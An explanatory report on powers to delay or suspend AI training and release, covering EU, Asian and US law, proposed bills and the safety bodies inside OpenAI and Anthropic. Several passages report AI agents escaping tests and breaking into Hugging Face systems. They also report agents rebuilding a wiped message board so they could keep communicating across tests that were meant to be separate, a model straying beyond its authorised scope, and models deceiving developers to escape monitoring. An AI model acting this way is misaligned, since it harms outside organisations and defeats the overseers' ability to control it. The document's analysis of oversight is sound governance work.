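# Powers to suspend or delay AI training and release

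## What a power to delay is, and which steps in AI development it can reach

A delay power is the authority to stop a step for a limited time, or until someone has met a condition, without making a final decision on the step itself. Suppose a company has trained an AI model and is about to sell access to it when its safety committee learns that the model will help users break into a computer network if they describe the request as a school exercise. A committee with a delay power could hold the release until engineers fix the problem. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, a board committee has this kind of authority and can, with the full board, "delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

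The committee in the example orders a hold, which delays a step before it begins. If customers had already been using the model, an order to withdraw it would have been a suspension, which interrupts something under way. "Halt" covers both. Most proposals for such powers concern frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

### Veto, prior approval, audit and advice

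A veto would let the committee refuse the release permanently, whatever the engineers did next. A delay can have the same effect if the committee orders the company to wait for a repair and nobody knows how to close the gap. Some politicians want a permanent ban. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, calls for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control" and points to a bill that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have drawn up. For anyone who thinks that no repair could make such a system safe, a delay only postpones the decision whether to ban it.

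Under a delay power, the company may launch on Monday unless the committee objects. Prior approval instead requires the committee to agree first, so an overworked or divided committee blocks the launch by doing nothing. Licensing is one form of prior approval. The US government has so far declined to require prior approval for frontier models. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that an executive order of June 2026 expressly withholds authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. A waiting period is a middle option between a delay power and prior approval. The company gives notice, the committee has a fixed number of days to examine the model, and the launch goes ahead if the committee raises no objection.

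In an audit, an examiner tests the model and reports any gaps, and the company decides what to do. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, works this way, with the companies' consent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that such cooperation doesn't guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They may see far more than a visiting tester does, but at most AI companies an outsider can ask, warn or publish and cannot stop anything, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues,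 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the major companies already test their models before release, and that nobody has explained what would make the companies act on the results.

Still, ordering a halt requires evidence, and much of it would come from audits. A panel of experts that advised California's governor in November 2026 therefore asked for both licensed auditors and emergency shutdown orders, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, since an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

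Advice is weaker still, since the adviser may have no right even to inspect the model, and managers could launch even if the committee recommended waiting. OpenAI's safety committee began in roughly this position, with a duty to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). By the time of OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), the committee could delay a release, while a separate advisory group still made recommendations to management. Both advice and an unused power to delay can nonetheless change what a company does. For example, engineers may close the gap before the committee meets because they expect it to object, which political scientists call an anticipated reaction.

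### The stages at which a halt could act

A frontier model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Training sets those numbers. In pretraining, the first large stage, computers process an enormous body of text and adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting what comes next. A hold at this point keeps the run from starting. In late 2026, Anthropic voluntarily moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a hold is easy to reverse because the company can start the run later, having lost some weeks. Evidence for imposing one is harder to get, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

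Reinforcement learning comes later in training. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or finding the weak point in a practice network, and a scorer, often another piece of software, grades each attempt. The training process then adjusts the weights to make highly graded behavior more likely. Because the model acts while it learns, sometimes with a web browser or a command line, it can do damage before it is released. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with such tools) in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so after a suspension they can resume where they stopped or return to an earlier copy. Returning to an earlier copy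 does not repair damage the model has already done to another company's systems.

A company's own staff often use a model, for instance to write code or do research, well before any customer sees it. A power that applies only to releases doesn't cover this internal deployment. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention, would also begin during internal deployment. Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on later ones, as Scripps News reported, and Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. A company can withdraw a model from its staff in an afternoon, but the model's work is harder to withdraw, because its code may already be running throughout the company and a successor it helped design may already be in training.

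When a company releases a model through its own servers, the model runs on the company's computers and customers receive only its answers. Because the weights never leave those computers, the company can cut off access for everyone. Anthropic did this in June 2026 after a US government order, and restored access in stages by 1 July. A suspension at this stage prevents new answers but cannot recall those already received.

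Agents are harder to stop completely. An agent may hold passwords, run on several companies' machines and have started other programs, and Perez points out that stopping it in one place may leave the activity running elsewhere. Unlike a train or a chemical plant, a capable agent may also work against the stop. After OpenAI wiped the message board that its agents had been using to communicate across tests meant to stay separate, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. This is a reason to prefer holds to suspensions where there is a choice, because a model that has not started running cannot resist.

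The last stage, publication of the weights, cannot be reversed. Anyone can then download the model, run it on private machines, remove its safeguards and pass on copies, and an order to the developer cannot reach those copies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this point when the company postponed an "open-weight" model of this kind in July 2025, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). A suspension is therefore close to useless after publication, so any hold has to come beforehand. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats irreversible release as a gap in British law, separate from the general lack of a power to stop deployment. It also observes that firms in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models.

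Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, and it can happen any time after training has produced something worth stealing. So the steps before publication are reversible only as long as the company keeps the weights secure.

### What the design of a delay power has to settle

Anyone who sets up a delay power over these steps has to answer seven questions:

- Holder: who may order the halt?
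- Object: which step does it stop, and for which companies and models?
- Trigger: what event or finding permits the halt, or requires it?
- Duration: how long may it last?
- Default at expiry: if the time runs out and the holder has not acted, does the step go ahead or stay stopped?
- Ending: what must the company do to have the halt lifted, who decides that it has done so, and can another authority override the halt, that is, lift or ignore it?
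- Review: who may challenge the halt, and before whom?

The order in the opening example has a holder (the committee), an object (the release), a trigger (the discovery of the gap) and an ending (the repair). It has no time limit, and so no default outcome at expiry, and the company has nowhere to appeal. Real proposals also define some of these elements more fully than others. Anthropic has shown US lawmakers a draft bill with an unusually exact trigger. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a release if the model imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than US$1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of human control. The committee in the example would probably not meet this high threshold, because it knows only that its model gives bad advice to people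 who claim to be students.

The British MPs' proposal has a looser trigger and covers much more. They want a new regulator that could interrupt dangerous training runs and tests, delay or forbid a deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator would therefore hold both a delay power and a veto. The California panel would have officials step in when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, which makes the company's refusal part of the trigger.

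A delay can last for a fixed period or until a condition is met. Anthropic's 14 days are a fixed period. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers a condition. Commenting on a pause that OpenAI made in August 2026, she argued that companies need "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety bar rather than a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A condition suits the repair better because nobody knows in advance how long the repair will take. But it also leaves the company unable to plan, and it gives a great deal of power to whoever judges whether the condition has been met. Perez treats the choice of judge as a separate question about whose knowledge counts. The company knows its model best but also has the most to gain from an early launch.

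### The case for delay and the case against

The argument for delay over a veto is that it requires less proof and its holder can correct a mistake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the purpose of delay as letting risk prevention catch up with what the models can do. To justify a delay on those grounds, an official need only show that a serious question is open and that time would help to answer it. For illustration, suppose a model is worth 100 to society over its life, a month's delay loses 5 of that, and a suspected fault would do 200 of harm if it is real. If engineers can find and repair the fault within the month, a hold is better than immediate release once the chance that the fault is real exceeds 2.5 per cent (5 divided by 200). A permanent refusal loses the whole 100, so it is better than release only above 50 per cent. If there turns out to be no fault, the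 company can release the model after the month, and society has lost 5. These advantages depend on someone using the month to learn about the fault or repair it, because otherwise the hold still loses 5 and only postpones the harm.

A power to delay can also do harm, be used in error or be abused. Delay holds back benefits along with dangers. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, recalls that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that if only one company must wait, it may fall behind its rivals while the world is no safer. Officials can err both by using the power and by failing to use it, which Perez illustrates with the stop button on an escalator. In February 2026 a man was caught in the steps of an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him without pressing the button, yet pressing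 it for no reason can throw other riders off their feet. An official can likewise fail to delay a dangerous model, or delay one that hospitals and security teams rely on. Delay is attractive mainly because it requires little proof, but that also makes it convenient for a government that wants to punish a company or favour its competitor, because the government need never prove its case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) complains that policy is slow but grants that governments have grave powers and should usually not use them in haste.

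These arguments became pressing in 2026, when AI agents being tested broke into outside organisations' systems. In June, the US government also had a leading model taken off the market, although no law had been written for that purpose. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that development was moving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. The California panel's recommendations and the British MPs' report were both published on 18 November, and both called for public officials to have the power to stop a dangerous system.

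## Which authorities can order a halt under AI law

Few AI laws let a public authority order a halt, and apparently none lets it stop a company from starting to train a model. The best evidence is a survey by Perez, who examined forty statutes, regulations, treaties, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI, and found that seven had binding provisions on stopping. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as traffic codes, and laws that only ban a particular output, such as deepfakes.

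The fraction depends heavily on that selection. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots, written mainly to protect users in distress, and nine are technical standards or corporate frameworks, which seldom have legal force. The list of seven is more informative than the fraction. It consists of the EU's AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean acts, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act.

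Perez counted a provision if it let an authority order an AI system or service to stop, obliged a company to stop it, or required the company to build in a way of stopping it. Suspending a single user's account did not count. This test covers more than powers to delay, since it includes permanent withdrawals and stops that a company must make on its own initiative. Under California's act, for example, a company that licenses its image generator to another firm must revoke the licence within 96 hours if that firm disables the hidden label that marks pictures as AI-made. State and local lawyers can sue to make the firm stop using the generator, but every other customer keeps it. The other six laws each give a public authority some power of its own to order a halt.

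Most of these halts apply to a service, its use or its sale. Only the AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two Korean acts provide for stopping a system while it is running. Under the AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must include a stop button or something similar, and employers using such systems must suspend them if they see signs of danger, but officials cannot operate the stop themselves. No law in the survey covers the servers that run AI products, the chips inside them or their power supply. Only voluntary documents, such as company safety policies, contain promises to delay development itself. The survey leaves out general powers that a government can use against an AI company, such as the export controls that the United States used against Anthropic in June 2026.

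### The European Commission and general-purpose models

Only one binding provision in Perez's survey applies to general-purpose models themselves, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, holds that power. The AI Act distinguishes models from systems, which are products built with a model, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide models, and national authorities supervise most systems. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the AI Office also handles systems whose maker built the underlying model, which would seem to include ChatGPT.

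The European Commission may "request" that a model provider meet its legal obligations, take measures that reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 93* page. A company that ignores such a request, deliberately or through negligence, can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, though withdrawing its main product from Europe might cost it more.

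Oddly, Article 93 requires more evidence for reducing a model's risks than for withdrawing the model. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk (roughly, a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole). For a withdrawal, the step need only be "necessary and appropriate". A careful official would probably gather the same evidence anyway, since the company could challenge the decision in court.

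The Commission can gather that evidence in stages, starting by requiring documents and information. If those are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting access, and again before requesting a measure. If the company then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

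Suppose the company in the opening example had already released its faulty model in Europe. The AI Office could test the model, and the Commission could ask the company to fix the fault or keep the model off the European market until it had. But Article 93 sets no time limit and no conditions for lifting a restriction, so the Commission would have to write those terms itself. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, gives providers the procedural rights that businesses have under the EU's general market surveillance rules (Springlex, 2024).

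Lawmakers and the Commission disagree about whether these powers cover a model that is still in training. A restriction can keep a finished model out of Europe, but it does not stop the training run that produces the model. According to the European Commission, providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it should at least know about the run. The Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market. However, KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that Article 55 obliges providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development.

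Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, say that the current rules do not apply to "the research, testing or development phase". The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejects this in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* He says that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model and the EU's internal market suffers. On his reading, the Act would cover a developer whose agents escaped from a test and attacked a European firm. Even so, the Commission would not have a general power over training. To stop a training run, it would have to wait until something had gone wrong, then probably rely on its authority to demand risk-reducing measures and argue that stopping the run counts as one.

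### What the Commission had done by December 2026

By December 2026, the Commission had not used Article 93 to take a model off the market, and it had not fined anyone over the summer's incidents. Its powers to enforce the rules on models took effect only on 2 August. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

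Asked by a journalist in September about OpenAI's agents, Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models "in extreme cases". The Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, conceded that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that the Commission always starts with a request for information and may then open investigations.

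The two companies' answers arrived on 24 November, KultureGeek reports. In December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, but a spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the case could depend on whether the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. It may therefore settle part of the argument about how far the Act applies to development.

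The break-in at Hugging Face became public in July, and the Commission was still collecting facts about it five months later, partly because of the date its powers took effect. The AI Office also has only about 125 staff, and both Benifei and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, say it needs far more. The New Indian Express reports that the EU also had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the American export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

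Politics may slow enforcement further, because most of the companies are American and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. In an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet, three civil society groups urge the leaders to ensure that the Act is fully enforced, up to removing models from the market (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The groups, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also ask the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about their own models, since the strictest obligations depend on those declarations.

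### National authorities and AI systems in the EU

The AI Act sets a clearer timetable for systems. Article 79 covers systems that present a risk, which the Act defines as the combination of a harm's probability and severity (Springlex, *Article 79*, 2024). Suppose a national authority finds that a program that ranks job applicants breaks the Act's rules. According to Perez, the authority must tell the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the program within a set period of no more than 15 working days. If the operator does not do enough in that time, the authority must itself restrict or ban the program on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. These measures are provisional, but if the EU later finds them justified, every member state must act against the program too.

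This power is closer to a delay power than anything in Article 93. The operator gets a few weeks to fix the product, and if the operator doesn't fix it in time, the product comes off the market.

Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the rules but is still dangerous. The authority must first evaluate the system and consult another national body, and can then require the operator to remove the risk by a set deadline. Other member states do not have to follow, although the Commission reviews whether the measure was justified. Under Article 83, the authority can restrict, ban or recall a high-risk system if it lacks its technical documentation or the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU rules, and the operator does not correct this. Missing paperwork is easy to prove, but checking for it will not catch a dangerous system whose paperwork is complete.

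All these powers concern products on the market or in use, so none of them would let a national authority interrupt a model's training. Authorities have also had little time to use them. Perez dates Articles 82 and 83 from 2 August 2026. Some duties on high-risk systems have not started, so authorities cannot yet act on breaches of them. The EU amended the Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. Uuk notes that the duty of some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights applies only from 2 December 2027.

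### China, South Korea and Vietnam

The Asian laws in the survey give officials more direct powers, as the texts that Perez reproduces show:

| Law | Who can order the halt | What stops | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | The regulators in charge of the service | The service | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious |
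| China, Measures on human-like AI services (2026) | Cybersecurity and other regulators | User registration or related services at first, then the service | A violation, and for a full stop a refusal to correct it or serious circumstances |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | The technology and the services based on it | A need to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
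| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | The Minister of Science and ICT | Whatever breaks the act, which may include offering the system | An investigation finds a breach |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence (in force March 2026) | The competent state agency | The system, through temporary suspension or recall | A serious incident, when the agency thinks a halt necessary |

The Chinese rules exist mainly to control information. Under the 2023 measures, for example, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. The 2026 measures, which cover chatbots that imitate people, deal more directly with safety. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Both sets of rules apply to services, and Perez finds nothing in them about stopping the underlying model.

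South Korea's older act comes closest to providing an emergency shutdown power. An agency head can "request" a shutdown, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The power applies only in narrow circumstances, but it doesn't require a finding that the company broke a rule. Perez doubts that it would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no office is responsible for using it. The newer act gives authority to a single minister, but he must investigate first and can act only against a violation.

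Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the five. After a serious incident, the company must repair, suspend or recall the system, and the agency can order a suspension whether or not the company has failed to act. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the agency can also intervene before an incident if it determines that they risk causing serious harm. This second power lasts only for a transition period of 12 to 18 months, after which the agency must wait for an incident. The law provides for temporary suspension, but its article on incidents doesn't set a maximum length or describe what would justify a restart.

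### American state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate frontier models mainly by requiring companies to report, and neither gives officials any authority to interrupt a model after they receive a report. For example, a developer must notify the state if a model deceives the developer to escape monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and so materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A developer that fails to report this faces a civil penalty. New York's law in its current form takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also relies mainly on disclosure, reporting and audit.

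California came closer to a shutdown rule with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, including its training run and every modified version under their control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability. The developer, not the state, would have decided when to use it, under conditions it had written down beforehand. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that depended on the model. Perez points out that only one other proposal he studied takes into account the harm a stop can do.

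### Proposals for new powers

The other proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced in the US House in July 2026 with a Republican cosponsor. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt after certain types of incident, which the bill defines. The order could stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend one pattern of use or shut the system down. Developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue would have to keep the ability to do all four. They would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records after a halt, which would help investigators and make a restart possible. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. The bill doesn't cover data-centre servers or specify the sequence of the four measures, and it would do little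 about training because it focuses on running models.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same month by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have the government license private auditors to check AI companies' safety claims. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order, even during development. Of the proposals in Congress described here, this is the clearest route to stopping a training run. Sexton mentions no maximum length for the order.

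Obernolte and Trahan had earlier published a discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) describes it as relying on transparency rules, independent audits and security testing. Its threshold would be 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, ten times the EU's figure. De Mooy accepts such a number as a first filter because a company can know it before training starts. But she warns that a small amount of additional training can make a model more dangerous while leaving it below the threshold.

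Sexton, who writes for the think tank Third Way, objects that neither bill requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model is safe enough. He wants mandatory vetting, a form of prior approval, but with any decision to block a model limited in time and as reversible as possible. Either the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is the government's testing body, or the private auditors could do the vetting, but Sexton sees problems with both. A government agency may be slow and exposed to pressure from the White House, while auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees may approve models too readily. The FRONTIER Act doesn't fully avoid either problem, since it relies on paid auditors to warn of danger and on a cabinet member to act on the warning.

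Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested a standards body with up to 30 days to review a model. Executive Order 14409, under which American companies may voluntarily show the government their models before release, also uses a 30-day period. De Mooy complains that the order leaves open when the period starts and what happens when it ends. A standards body would face the same questions. Unless companies had to wait for the result before launching, the body would in effect be giving advice.

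Amodei wants the government to have the authority to block a release. Anthropic's draft bill would grant that authority, but only against imminent, large-scale harm. Perez recounts that when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June, the company accepted such a power in principle but said it should be part of a process "grounded in technical facts". Unless the statute specifies when a block ends or what repair would lift it, the power amounts to a veto. By contrast, Amodei's proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research has a fixed length, and it would apply before any release.

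None of this was law when Perez completed his survey in early October 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was then before a House subcommittee. It and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. According to Uuk, Democrats won both chambers in the November elections partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. The sponsors could reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, but the president opposes regulating the industry, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

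## Oversight bodies inside AI companies and what they can stop

No American AI law lets an official hold a frontier model before its release, so for now people inside the company that built it are best placed to do so. Managers can postpone a launch whenever they choose, but oversight depends on whether anyone can make them delay one they want. At OpenAI, a committee of directors has that authority, at least on paper. Anthropic's trustees can only change who sits on the company's board. Both companies have let in outside evaluators, who can inspect and report but apparently cannot stop anything.

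### What OpenAI's committee may stop

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets its authority from a written resolution that the OpenAI nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. Two years later, OpenAI had not published the resolution.

In October 2025, the committee's powers became part of an agreement with two American states. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have opposed the plan but agreed not to in exchange for conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lets the committee require the company to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG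 Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes the same condition.

The committee may halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. If the model in the opening example passed every test in the company's safety policy and the committee then learned about the school-exercise trick, the committee could hold the release without showing that the model had crossed a threshold. The published conditions set no time limit on a halt and don't describe what would end one.

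The memorandum also requires the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. On paper, this gives the committee a form of prior approval as well as a power to delay. The contract is not public either, so Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates who criticised the restructuring, cannot tell which actions need the committee's approval. It also points out that OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025 and doesn't mention the committee's power to demand safety measures.

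The conditions are less clear on whether the committee can stop training. The words "up to and including" suggest that halting a release is the strongest measure it can demand, which would mean it could not demand a halt to training. But the committee also oversees safety practices in "model development". If its approval right covers everything it oversees, OpenAI would need its agreement for risky training too.

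This gap matters because the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face happened before any release. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a security test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company repaired it and resumed its security tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. If the committee can halt only releases, it could not have ordered an end to the test even if it had known. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

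### Who sits on the committee and who could overrule it

In November 2025 the committee had four members, all directors of the nonprofit. Altman had left it in 2024. The nonprofit's board presumably chooses the members, since the committee belongs to it, but neither state's published conditions specify this. The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He may not sit on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

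The other three members sat on both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, so did all ten of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter in the summer of 2026. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. The same people are thus supposed to consider revenue when they plan a product but disregard it when they judge whether the product is safe. Six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including two who run companies that are OpenAI customers.

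OpenAI's nonprofit has a financial reason to favour speed. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that the nonprofit will receive additional shares in the company if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worry that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases.

The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap by requiring a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, with a deadline of late October 2026. In September, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. His appointment would meet the condition as long as he stays off the company's board. He is also unlikely to take the company's assurances on trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track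 to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Neither set of published conditions includes a procedure for overriding the committee. The nonprofit's board appointed the committee's members and granted its powers, so it could probably replace the members or narrow the powers. It would have to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but would not need his consent. Abolishing the power to halt releases would be harder, because that would break the memorandum, which neither party can end alone. Outside shareholders have even less influence. They can remove some of the company's directors with a two-thirds vote, but not Kolter.

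Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also, in principle, intervene if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. However, they would first have to learn of the decision, and the committee's proceedings are confidential.

The committee has a similar difficulty because it depends on the company for most of its information. Its members are part-time, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. By contrast, Kolter testified in 2026 that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*. In the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

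If those 200 people are afraid to report a problem, the committee may never hear of it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, have written to the committee to warn of this. They write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. They are in a dispute with the company, but the danger they describe would exist at any company where a few part-time directors rely on employees to report problems.

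### Kolter's testimony and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most important roles*). He said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", a milder description of its power than the memorandum gives.

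Six months later, Kolter testified at the trial in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, adds that he reported no pushback from the company.

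The informal delays were possible because a launch had to wait for the committee's final review, as it would under prior approval. So the committee seems to cause most of its delays by taking the time it needs, and seldom has to formally request one. Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its authority at all, though as its chair he had an interest in showing that it works. In the quoted passage, he doesn't identify the models or say how long they waited or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays that caused them little trouble.

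In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during tests. It is unclear who made the decision, which The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* attributes only to the company. The committee may have refused approval, its questions may have persuaded managers to give up the October date, or managers may have withdrawn the model before the committee reviewed it.

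If managers acted alone, they were cautious about this model, but the case is not evidence that the committee could have stopped them if they had not been. OpenAI could settle the matter by disclosing what the committee did. Earlier that month, Not For Private Gain had asked the company to include this kind of information in its first annual report on its mission.

### Anthropic's trustees and an earlier safety board

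Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on the company. As Anthropic described it in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), five trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. The number of directors they could elect was to grow to a majority of the board.

The trustees cannot order anyone to hold a release. If they thought a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen to tell the chief executive to wait, or replace them with directors who would. This could work in a long disagreement about how the company treats risk, but it is too slow for a fault found a few days before launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

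OpenAI once shared a review body, the Deployment Safety Board, with Microsoft, its largest early investor. The board was supposed to approve new models before their release, so it could in theory hold one back. Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board approved it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the board in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She thought the model itself posed no great risk but that the company needed "to set strong precedents" for more powerful ones, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

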